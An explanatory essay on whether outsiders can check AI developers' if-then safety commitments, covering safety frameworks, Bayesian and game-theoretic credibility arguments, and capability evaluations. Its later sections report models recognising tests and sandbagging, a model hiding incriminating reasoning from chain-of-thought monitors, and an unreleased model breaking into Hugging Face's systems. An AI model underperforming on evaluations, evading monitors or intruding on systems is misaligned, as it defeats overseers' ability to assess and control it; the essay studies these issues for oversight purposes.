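# Can outsiders check AI developers' promises to pause or add safeguards before the promises fall due?

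## What is an if-then commitment, and what have AI developers promised?

An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer to take a stated action (the response) if a stated condition (the trigger) is met. The trigger is usually a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability in a model, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The response may be stronger security, a restricted release, or a halt to training. Developers publish these promises in documents generally known as safety frameworks. The best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. They are company policies, and Anthropic calls its own "voluntary".

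People who work on AI disagree about how soon dangerous abilities will arrive, and some doubt that they ever will. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) argues that both camps can accept an if-then commitment, because a sceptic who turns out to be right gives up almost nothing. Christopher Painter is policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and advises companies on their frameworks. He also thinks these commitments change behaviour early, because managers hire more security and safety staff once they see that missing safeguards could hold up the next model. This is plausible, but it is his impression as an adviser.

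### A worked example: the model as weapons adviser

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, gave a detailed example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He argued that a person with the right experience and a modest budget could make some chemical and biological weapons. Few people have that experience, and fewer still want to misuse it. But an expert might coach a novice remotely through messages, photographs and video, and an AI model that could do the same would give every user an expert adviser. Karnofsky acknowledged that experts dispute how easy these biological weapons are to make, and that researchers were still testing whether remote coaching works.

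His trigger was a model whose advice could give a malicious person a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He gives example figures in his footnotes, such as a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months.

In response, the developer may offer such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It must also keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or store the model. Karnofsky wrote that in practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

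To find out whether a model has reached the trigger, the developer runs a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. The ideal test, which nobody can run, would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group without the model. A close substitute has volunteers attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless material, which is slow and expensive. Most evaluations in 2024 were much cheaper tests, such as sets of questions on chemistry and biology.

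If a model does badly on an inexpensive test made up of questions that any competent adviser could answer, the developer has good reason to think the danger is not close. The developer learns little from a good score, because answering questions is far easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. Even a bad score can mislead if the testers prompted the model poorly or gave it too few tools.

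Developers therefore often set an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level to give themselves time to act. Under its 2023 policy, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms. It aimed to set the early-warning threshold sixfold below the dangerous level, so that a model just under the threshold at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be short of that level. Google DeepMind added a newer version of this idea, called Tracked Capability Levels, in April 2026. As *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, explains, reaching one of these levels triggers a proportionate assessment and mitigation process before the model gets to a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for its main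 thresholds.

### Who controls each part

A working policy needs a trigger, a response, someone to run the test, someone to rule on the result, terms for exceptions, and terms for amending the policy. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) sets out all six. The table shows how they apply to the policy's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

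| Part | Terms in Anthropic's policy of 15 October 2024 | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and deploy CBRN weapons | Anthropic, which treats its detailed list of worrying capabilities as sensitive |
| Test | A full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements | Anthropic's staff, who add outside findings "when available" |
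| Decision | A judgment on whether the model is far enough below the threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Response | The "ASL-3" standards against misuse and against theft of the weights | Anthropic writes the standards; the same two people judge whether it has met them |
| Exceptions | Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent protection | Anthropic, which promises to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
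| Amendment | The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and Anthropic publishes them before they take effect | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. A determination is a developer's formal decision that a model has or has not crossed a threshold. To keep its ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, a determination called a rule-out. It promised to act as though the model had crossed the threshold if it could not show this. Applying the promised safeguards for this reason is called precautionary activation. A developer can therefore apply them without ever finding that the model is dangerous.

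Outsiders have a small role. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body, receives the reports and gives its view on amendments, but the board approves them. Anthropic also promised a roughly annual third-party review, limited to whether the company had followed its main procedures. According to a footnote, where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic acts on the judgment of the officer or the chief executive and aims to clarify the wording in the next version. Their interpretation therefore prevails even if an outsider reasonably reads the text differently.

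OpenAI divides the work differently but also keeps it in-house. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group then advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that a safety committee of its foundation's board may oversee the company's determinations.

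### From one policy to twelve

Painter recalls that METR formulated the idea in early 2023 with advice from the researcher Paul Christiano and others. Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its framework on 17 May 2024, according to the version list on its *Frontier safety* page.

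That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to seek their home governments' input on the thresholds, but only "as appropriate".

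Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published frameworks. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covered the other eight signatories in December 2025. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The original sixteen had promised to publish theirs by a summit in France in early 2025. At most four of the six companies without frameworks signed late, so at least two original signatories had still not published one most of a year after the deadline.

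The early adopters have kept revising their frameworks. Anthropic reached its ninth version, numbered 3.4, on 8 July 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* still listed it as the newest on 19 November. Google DeepMind is on its fourth version. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

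### Three promises in the companies' own words

The frameworks look alike from a distance. Up close, the promises differ a good deal in how much they bind.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 15 October 2024, included a promise for the case where Anthropic had a model that needed the ASL-3 security standard before the standard was ready. If another model in training turned out to be equally or more capable, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The promise is firm and names a specific action. The contents of the standard are also public. It covers theft by criminals, terrorists and most other attackers, but not states that target the company. Anthropic replaced this promise with narrower ones in February 2026.

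Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy models that reach the High level "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI is promising to achieve a result, and it decides when the risks have been reduced enough.

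In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model set off an early warning before the safeguards were ready, "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". Its example of such a protocol was a more precise early-warning test. Under that wording, a developer could respond to a warning by improving the test, continue training, and still meet its commitment. The company also left the safeguards for each threshold to be decided case by case, as the Carnegie Endowment primer points out.

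The triggers vary too. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, compared early wordings for biological weapons. Google DeepMind's was "significantly enabling a non-expert", OpenAI's was "meaningfully improved assistance" for anyone with basic training in the field, and Anthropic's was an ability to "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe. None of these includes a number like his 10 percent. He thought the vagueness was tolerable while models failed easy tests, because such models are below the threshold on almost any interpretation, but that it would matter once models passed and developers had to design harder tests. Cybersecurity has plainly reached that stage, since OpenAI designated a model Critical for the first time in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026).

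### What developers publish about their tests

Much of what the public knows about these evaluations comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models on tests and safeguards. The card for Anthropic's Claude 3 models, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes at length, is a typical example. Anthropic compared people answering harmful biological questions with Claude 3 against people who had only internet search. It reported that people using the model without safeguards were slightly more accurate and saved some time, while those using it with safeguards showed no change. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its thresholds, but acknowledged that weak scores on some experimental tests might mean it had failed to draw out the model's full ability.

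A system card covers one model and is usually published the day that model is released, so it leaves out models the company runs only for its own staff. A risk report is meant to fill that gap by periodically covering the risks from all of a developer's models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic now promises one every three to six months, but includes unreleased models only if they could pose significantly greater risks than models in an earlier report, through misaligned behaviour or by automating research. The company must describe the threats, the models' abilities and the safeguards together, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. It may redact parts of the public version, but must disclose that each redaction exists.

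### Promising to pause and announcing a pause

A conditional promise to pause binds the developer only when its condition is met. A declared pause is a halt or delay that a developer says it has made, whether or not it had promised one. News coverage tends to confuse the two, though they are evidence of different things.

A developer may pause without having promised to. In an April 2026 note on its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it remains free to stop development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require it. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had been pausing internal training and holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which is a much broader condition than reaching a named threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for caution: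 a security incident in which an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Only the evidence about Astra bears directly on a capability threshold, so a reader cannot tell from the reasons alone how much of the caution was required and how much was voluntary.

A developer that has its safeguards ready when a model reaches the threshold keeps its promise without pausing training. Anthropic expected this to be the usual case in 2024, when it wrote that its strongest restrictions "should rarely be necessary". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer kept its promise from whether it announced a pause alone.

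An outsider checking any of these promises wants to know whether the model crossed the threshold, whether the developer changed the threshold or the promise along the way, and whether the developer did what it had promised. The developer holds most of the evidence on the first question because it runs the tests and decides whether the threshold was crossed. Changes to the published text are easier to follow because companies number their versions, but a confidential list of capabilities or an executive's reading of an ambiguous clause can change without a new version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve documents, with a median score of about 18 percent, and found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them.

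## What can an outsider learn about a promise before its trigger is reached?

Suppose two AI developers publish the same safety framework. Each promises to stop training if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon and the safeguards are not ready. Only one of them will keep this promise. Until one of them has such a model, the promise doesn't yet require either to pause. Both run their tests, publish system cards and release products, and an outsider who watches them for a year sees no difference.

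If a company promises to publish a report every June, anyone can check in July. But a promise about a dangerous model is conditional, so outsiders have nothing to check until such a model exists. By then, it is late for people who relied on the promise to ask for a law or a firmer commitment instead.

Outsiders also can't tell why a developer hasn't announced that a model has crossed a threshold. All its models may be below the threshold, a model may have crossed it unnoticed because the tests drew out too little of its ability, or the developer may have noticed a crossing and told nobody.

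### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much each observation should count. The outsider starts with the odds that the developer will keep its promise. The outsider then multiplies those odds by the probability of seeing the observation from a developer that will keep its promise (a keeper), divided by the probability of seeing it from one that will not (a breaker). The percentages below are assumptions, because nobody has measured them.

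| What the outsider observes, in order | Chance of this from a keeper | Chance of this from a breaker | Probability that the developer is a keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 50% |
| A year in which no model reaches the trigger | Same as for a breaker | Same as for a keeper | 50% |
| The developer publishes a framework | 100% | 90% | About 53% |
| It also builds the promised safeguards early | 80% | 30% | About 75% |

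The outsider starts at even odds, and the uneventful year doesn't change them. The framework multiplies the odds by 100/90, raising them to about 1.11 to one, a probability of about 53 percent. The early safeguards multiply the odds by 80/30, or about 2.67, raising them to nearly three to one, a probability of about 75 percent.

That last step depends heavily on the assumption that breakers build early safeguards 30 percent of the time. If they did so 60 percent of the time, the outsider's estimate that the developer will keep its promise would end at about 60 percent. If they did so as often as keepers, the estimate would stay at 53 percent. However responsible an act looks, it helps outsiders distinguish keepers from breakers only to the extent that breakers are less likely to do it.

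For the uneventful year, the table assumes the outsider knows that no model reached the trigger, but an outsider can observe only that the developer announced nothing. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a crossing during the year, that a keeper would always announce it, and that a breaker would hide it half the time. The chance of a year without an announcement is then 80 percent for a keeper and 90 percent for a breaker, so the outsider should lower the probability that the developer is a keeper from 50 percent to 47.

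### Why a sincere developer might break its promise

The example assumes that each developer already knows whether it will keep its promise. But a developer can mean what it promises and still not do it when the time comes, for a reason that the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) worked out for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion*.

One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. It would like people to believe that it will never pay for flood protection there, but they can see that once houses are standing, protecting them will be the sensible choice. So people build, and the army's engineers then put up dams and levees, even though the government's goals have not changed.

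The general argument concerns a plan with two periods. A policymaker choosing the best plan at the start considers both what the second-period policy will do and how people's expectation of it affects their first-period choices. By the second period, those choices are fixed, so a policymaker who then does what is best in the circumstances ignores the effect of expectations and departs from the original plan. The two policies are the same only if the expected policy didn't influence first-period choices, or if that influence made no difference to the outcome. Kydland and Prescott say explicitly that short-sightedness is not the cause of the departure.

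A promise to pause has a similar structure. Much of its benefit comes early, if it reassures regulators, customers and cautious recruits. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the developer has already had that benefit and must weigh pausing against the earnings from what is probably its most capable model yet. A developer that expects to make more promises has a reason to protect its reputation by keeping this one, but the strength of that reason depends on how long it thinks it will need other people's trust.

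Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules instead of deciding case by case. This is hard to apply to safety frameworks because a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did with its pause promise in February 2026.

### Promises that are costly to break, and acts that are costly to fake

One solution is to attach a heavy penalty to breaking the promise, or to make breaking it impossible. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalled how, in graduate school, he came to the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, a general who has burned the bridge behind him cannot retreat, and the enemy knows it. Schelling later applied this idea to nuclear threats, advising leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*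 (Reiter, 2025) quotes this advice and disputes how far states ever followed it.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can signal that they will follow through on a commitment. They can tie their hands by arranging to be worse off later if they back down, for instance by making a public pledge that voters will punish them for abandoning. They can also sink costs by spending something at the outset, such as by mobilising troops. A developer's public promise to pause is an attempt at hand-tying, while money it spends on security years ahead of need is closer to a sunk cost. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He acknowledged that the model's reason for ruling out bluffing does not seem to apply in every real case.

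According to *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), a paper on AI and cooperation, behaviour can serve as a signal only if faking it leaves the faker worse off overall. Either method has to meet this condition, and publishing a framework hardly does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled that year. Almost any large developer can produce such a document, so publishing one does little to show which developers will keep their promises.

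CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied these ideas to AI. It classes public commitments to test models as hand-tying, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. It adds two more types. Installment costs, such as the cost of sustained verification, fall due in the future. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can recover them later depending on how it behaves. One example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret. CSET also warns that companies may see these costs differently from governments.

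How well any of this works depends on how much the promiser could gain by breaking its word. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Hand-tying, which attaches a penalty to breaking the promise, would work only if the penalty outweighed what even an aggressive government stood to gain. If the gain were large enough, such a government would act restrained until it had the advantage, then break its word. Sunk costs, which are borne up front whether or not the promise is kept, work less well. They don't change the later choice to keep or break the promise, and an aggressive government is the most willing to bear them because it has the most to gain from being believed.

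Patell and Guest also point out that intentions change, because new people take over and existing ones change their minds, which they call the "type shift" problem. A board that fully intends to pause cannot guarantee that its successors will.

The argument concerns states, and a degree of advantage that may never be possible, but a weaker form of it applies to companies. The more a model at the threshold is worth, the more a company that intends to break its promise would spend beforehand on appearing likely to keep it.

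This is a reason to be careful with the 80 and 30 percent in the worked example. Early safeguards are arguably informative because they resemble a reducible cost. A developer that has them ready can release the model on time without breaking its promise, and so recovers some of the expense. A developer that would have released the model without them gains less. But it may want them for other reasons, since good security also protects its trade secrets, and that would narrow the gap between developers that would keep their promises and those that would break them.

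### Does precise wording help?

Outsiders can punish a developer for breaking a promise only if they can agree that it did, so the promise's wording matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed attempt to grade that wording. Researchers at SaferAI drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions. They graded each of the twelve published frameworks on every criterion, from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (exemplary). Commitments worded "we may consider" scored lower than those worded "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two more reviewed every score, and the group published its reasons for each of the 780 results.

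Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which the researchers describe as aspirational. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most of them could have adopted firmer wording that other companies already used.

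Vague wording in a promise is weak evidence about what a developer intends, though it does make the developer much harder to hold to account afterwards. A developer that plans to break its promise would want a clause that nobody can prove it broke, but honest developers may want the same flexibility. Reiter argues that national leaders usually avoid binding themselves because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. A developer might similarly fear that a false alarm or a badly chosen threshold would force it into an unwarranted pause.

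A precise draft also does not guarantee a precise final promise. The SaferAI researchers note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which the company released in July 2025, exceeded them on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework in August left them out. The order of events does not establish why xAI removed them.

The grades have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They took each text at face value and checked whether it described a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model. The method also overrates companies that write detailed promises and ignore them, and underrates careful companies that publish little. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, which grades safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5 percent and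 Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

### Safeguards and duties that come due early

Actual safeguards are better evidence than descriptions of them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the protections on new models because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. These precautions put some burden on the companies but also let them keep selling the models, so they are weaker evidence of what the companies would do if they could keep a promise only by withholding a model.

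Anyone with access to a model can try to get past its refusals, but hardly anyone outside the company can see how well it guards the model's weights. A safeguard that is in place early also may not work. According to developers' own figures, which Bengio and colleagues collected, attackers using prompt injection (inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards) still succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

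Frameworks also contain duties that apply whether or not a model is dangerous. A developer may have promised, for example, to publish test results with each release or a risk report every few months. These duties are easy to check, and a failure is more informative than a success. Suppose a developer that would keep its promise to pause or add safeguards misses such a duty 2 percent of the time, and one that would break that promise misses it 15 percent of the time. If an outsider again starts with a 50 percent estimate that the developer will keep its promise, seeing it do the duty should raise the estimate only to about 54 percent, while seeing it fail should lower the estimate to about 12 percent.

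Some developers have failed in this way. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document much like a system card), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The six Seoul signatories without a framework are another example. The drop to 12 percent would be too harsh for a company that was merely late or disorganised, but outsiders have little reason to expect a developer that neglects an easy duty to fulfil a more demanding one.

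### The record on other promises

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that asking how to make commitments credible may be the wrong approach, because AI work is so hard for outsiders to evaluate. It proposes also looking at the signals that organisations give off in their ordinary business. Outsiders can look, for example, at a company's record on earlier promises.

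The best-studied promises are eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023, and that Apple joined in 2024. They included red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), protecting model weights, and reporting publicly on models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own published material up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator the material showed the company had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

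The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only a few months earlier. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while those that signed that September averaged 45 percent.

A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept the promise without saying so. This matters most for the security of model weights, where scores were lowest. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. Scoring Palantir zero in one place and full marks in the other would account for the difference exactly. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. The result is discouraging because, of all the White House commitments, this one most resembles the security measures that safety frameworks promise.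 But companies have good reasons not to describe their defences.

That excuse is much weaker for public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. Only five of the sixteen received the point for reporting their safety evaluations.

Some of the high scores also mean little. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92 percent, but companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, and a company that breaks its promises would also advertise its products.

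Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Score for its safety framework | Score on the White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for the framework) | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The two rankings are similar, but both studies reward published documents, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to do well in each whether or not it is more reliable. The White House scores also don't show that the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment partly because the public cannot tell whether companies did anything they would not have done anyway.

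Neither study includes the most important kind of case, in which a developer must give up revenue or a lead over its rivals to keep its promise. The framework grades concern what companies wrote. A company could meet the White House commitments while releasing its models on schedule, and none of the 30 indicators requires it to have withheld a model or stopped training one. A good record on those commitments is some evidence of competence and good faith, but much weaker evidence that a developer would carry out a pause that required such a sacrifice, because Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to a developer that has been sincere throughout.

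## How can outsiders tell whether a capability threshold was crossed?

Nobody can run the ideal test of a dangerous ability, so a developer uses safer tests and a good deal of judgement to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The table shows the usual steps, based on version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Step | Who controls it | Which way an error pushes the result | What the public usually sees |
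|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a proxy, a safer task that stands in for the danger | The developer, often with outside specialists | Towards "crossed" if the proxy is too easy, and "not crossed" if it is too hard or omits a dangerous skill | A description, but few of the questions |
| Draw out the model's best performance | The developer, or an outside tester with access | Almost always towards "not crossed" | Scattered details of the method |
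| Score the results | Whoever ran the test | Either way | Scores, sometimes with a margin of error |
| Set a cut-off | The developer | Towards "not crossed" if it is too high, and "crossed" if it is too low | Sometimes the number, less often the reason for it |
| Add expert judgement | The developer, which picks the experts | Either way | A summary |
| Decide | The developer's leaders | Either way, though delay and lost sales are reasons to prefer "not crossed" | The decision and some reasons, possibly redacted |

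### From a threshold to a determination

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its biology tests of the model show these steps in practice. A model reaches the Critical threshold for biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without human help. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four prediction tasks that OpenAI used as proxies. In one, Astra predicted which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. In another, it predicted how well three bat coronaviruses would enter cells through the receptors of various mammals, and OpenAI compared its answers with unpublished laboratory results. OpenAI acknowledged that this task is less relevant to a threat than the design problem it stands in for.

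Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step they call elicitation. OpenAI uses the model's most capable settings, its best supporting software, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It still treats the result as a "lower bound", because users may later find better methods. Two testers can get very different results from the same model. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks when Anthropic ran the test and 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable.

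Developers have more choice in how they score a test. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on one attempt at each task. According to AI Lab Watch, the score rose to about 0.72 when the company later recalculated it to allow several attempts. Someone misusing a model can usually try again, so a single attempt probably understates the danger.

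Whether a score is evidence that a threshold was crossed depends on the cut-off. On the gene-therapy task, OpenAI set a preliminary cut-off of 0.60 after taking expert advice, and Astra scored 0.53. If OpenAI had set it at 0.50, Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would both have reached that cut-off. For the other three tasks, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and held internal discussions, and it wrote each time that setting a cut-off was difficult. Astra scored well below the cut-off on all three. Readers can see how close each score was to its cut-off, but they have to trust that the cut-offs correspond to real danger.

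The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which also weighs other evidence, such as how reliable the tests were. The group can decide whether the model crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, which may include laboratory studies or outside assessors. If the model scored below the cut-off on every automated test, the group may conclude that it is below the threshold and stop there. The process could therefore end without a deeper investigation because the tests failed to bring out the model's full abilities or a cut-off was too high.

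Finding that a model has crossed a threshold can be easier, as Astra's cybersecurity tests show. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, because in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and then exploited another that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests run by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

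One successful attack is good evidence that a model can carry out such attacks, whereas a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did something wrong. Outsiders can also check a success more easily. OpenAI said it was reporting the two previously unknown flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm whether they are real. Nobody outside the company can confirm a conclusion that a model lacks a capability if that conclusion depends on private tests.

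### Why rule-outs weaken as models improve

Once models pass the easy tests, ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold depends on harder ones, and in time models saturate those too. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them or shows how far they are from danger. For Astra, OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests for its lower threshold, High, because they were saturated. It is considering retiring a laboratory troubleshooting test with a cut-off of 36 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 48 percent on that test, or 63 percent after an adjustment for refusals.

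Saturation also gives a developer a reason to discount a worrying result. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained to be helpful without refusing scored within the range the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. It added that the test appeared saturated. That may well be true, but it would mean that a high score does little to show whether the model crossed the threshold, even though a low score would have counted as reassurance.

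Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that this had become more common, and that models in experiments sometimes did worse in tests than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that internally it seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The effect on its behaviour had so far been modest.

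One way to catch sandbagging is to read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. METR used another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). This check may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. These findings don't show that Astra sandbagged in its capability tests, but they give outsiders less reason to rely on a chain of thought that shows no signs of sandbagging.

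Proxies can also become worse measures of the danger they stand for. OpenAI used to test whether models could design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, with other AI models judging the designs. It retired the test partly because a more capable model might just be copying the judges' mistakes. Proxies can exaggerate ability too. When METR gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks, its code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review.

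When developers have fewer useful tests, they rely more on comparison and judgement. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, arguing that the model's research abilities were comparable to those of its earlier Mythos 5 and that it was not close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. Any mistake in the determination about Mythos 5 would carry over to this one, and Anthropic's determinations on AI research are disputed.

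Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of system cards, thought Anthropic was right to release Claude Opus 4.6 with its existing safeguards. But in *Claude Opus 4.6* he wrote that the company's process "is breaking down" and might lead to the wrong decision on the next model. Anthropic has since moved away from yes-or-no determinations. Its February 2026 policy puts more weight on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This approach probably reflects more fairly what the tests can support, but it gives outsiders fewer definite claims to check.

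### Safeguards without a finding

A developer that cannot rule out a crossing can apply the promised safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this for its CBRN threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two main pieces of evidence that the model might have crossed the threshold: it did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic had still not determined whether the model crossed the threshold, and wrote that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to it.

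Precautionary activation lets a developer add safeguards without waiting for the tests. If Anthropic had required a definite finding before adding them, it might have released a dangerous model with weak protections, or delayed a harmless one for months.

When a developer applies safeguards before determining whether a model has crossed the threshold, outsiders can't tell from the safeguards whether it has. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. Unless the developer later publishes an answer, outsiders also can't learn whether its early warnings came too soon or too late, which would help them judge its next determination. Once the safeguards are running, the developer has less reason to settle the question, unless it wants to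 remove them. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Uncertainty about one model can extend to others. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 without the stronger safeguards, saying it remained below the thresholds of concern. AI Lab Watch objected that Anthropic repeatedly described Sonnet 4 as less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe. The comparison offers little reassurance because it is unknown whether Opus 4 itself crossed a threshold.

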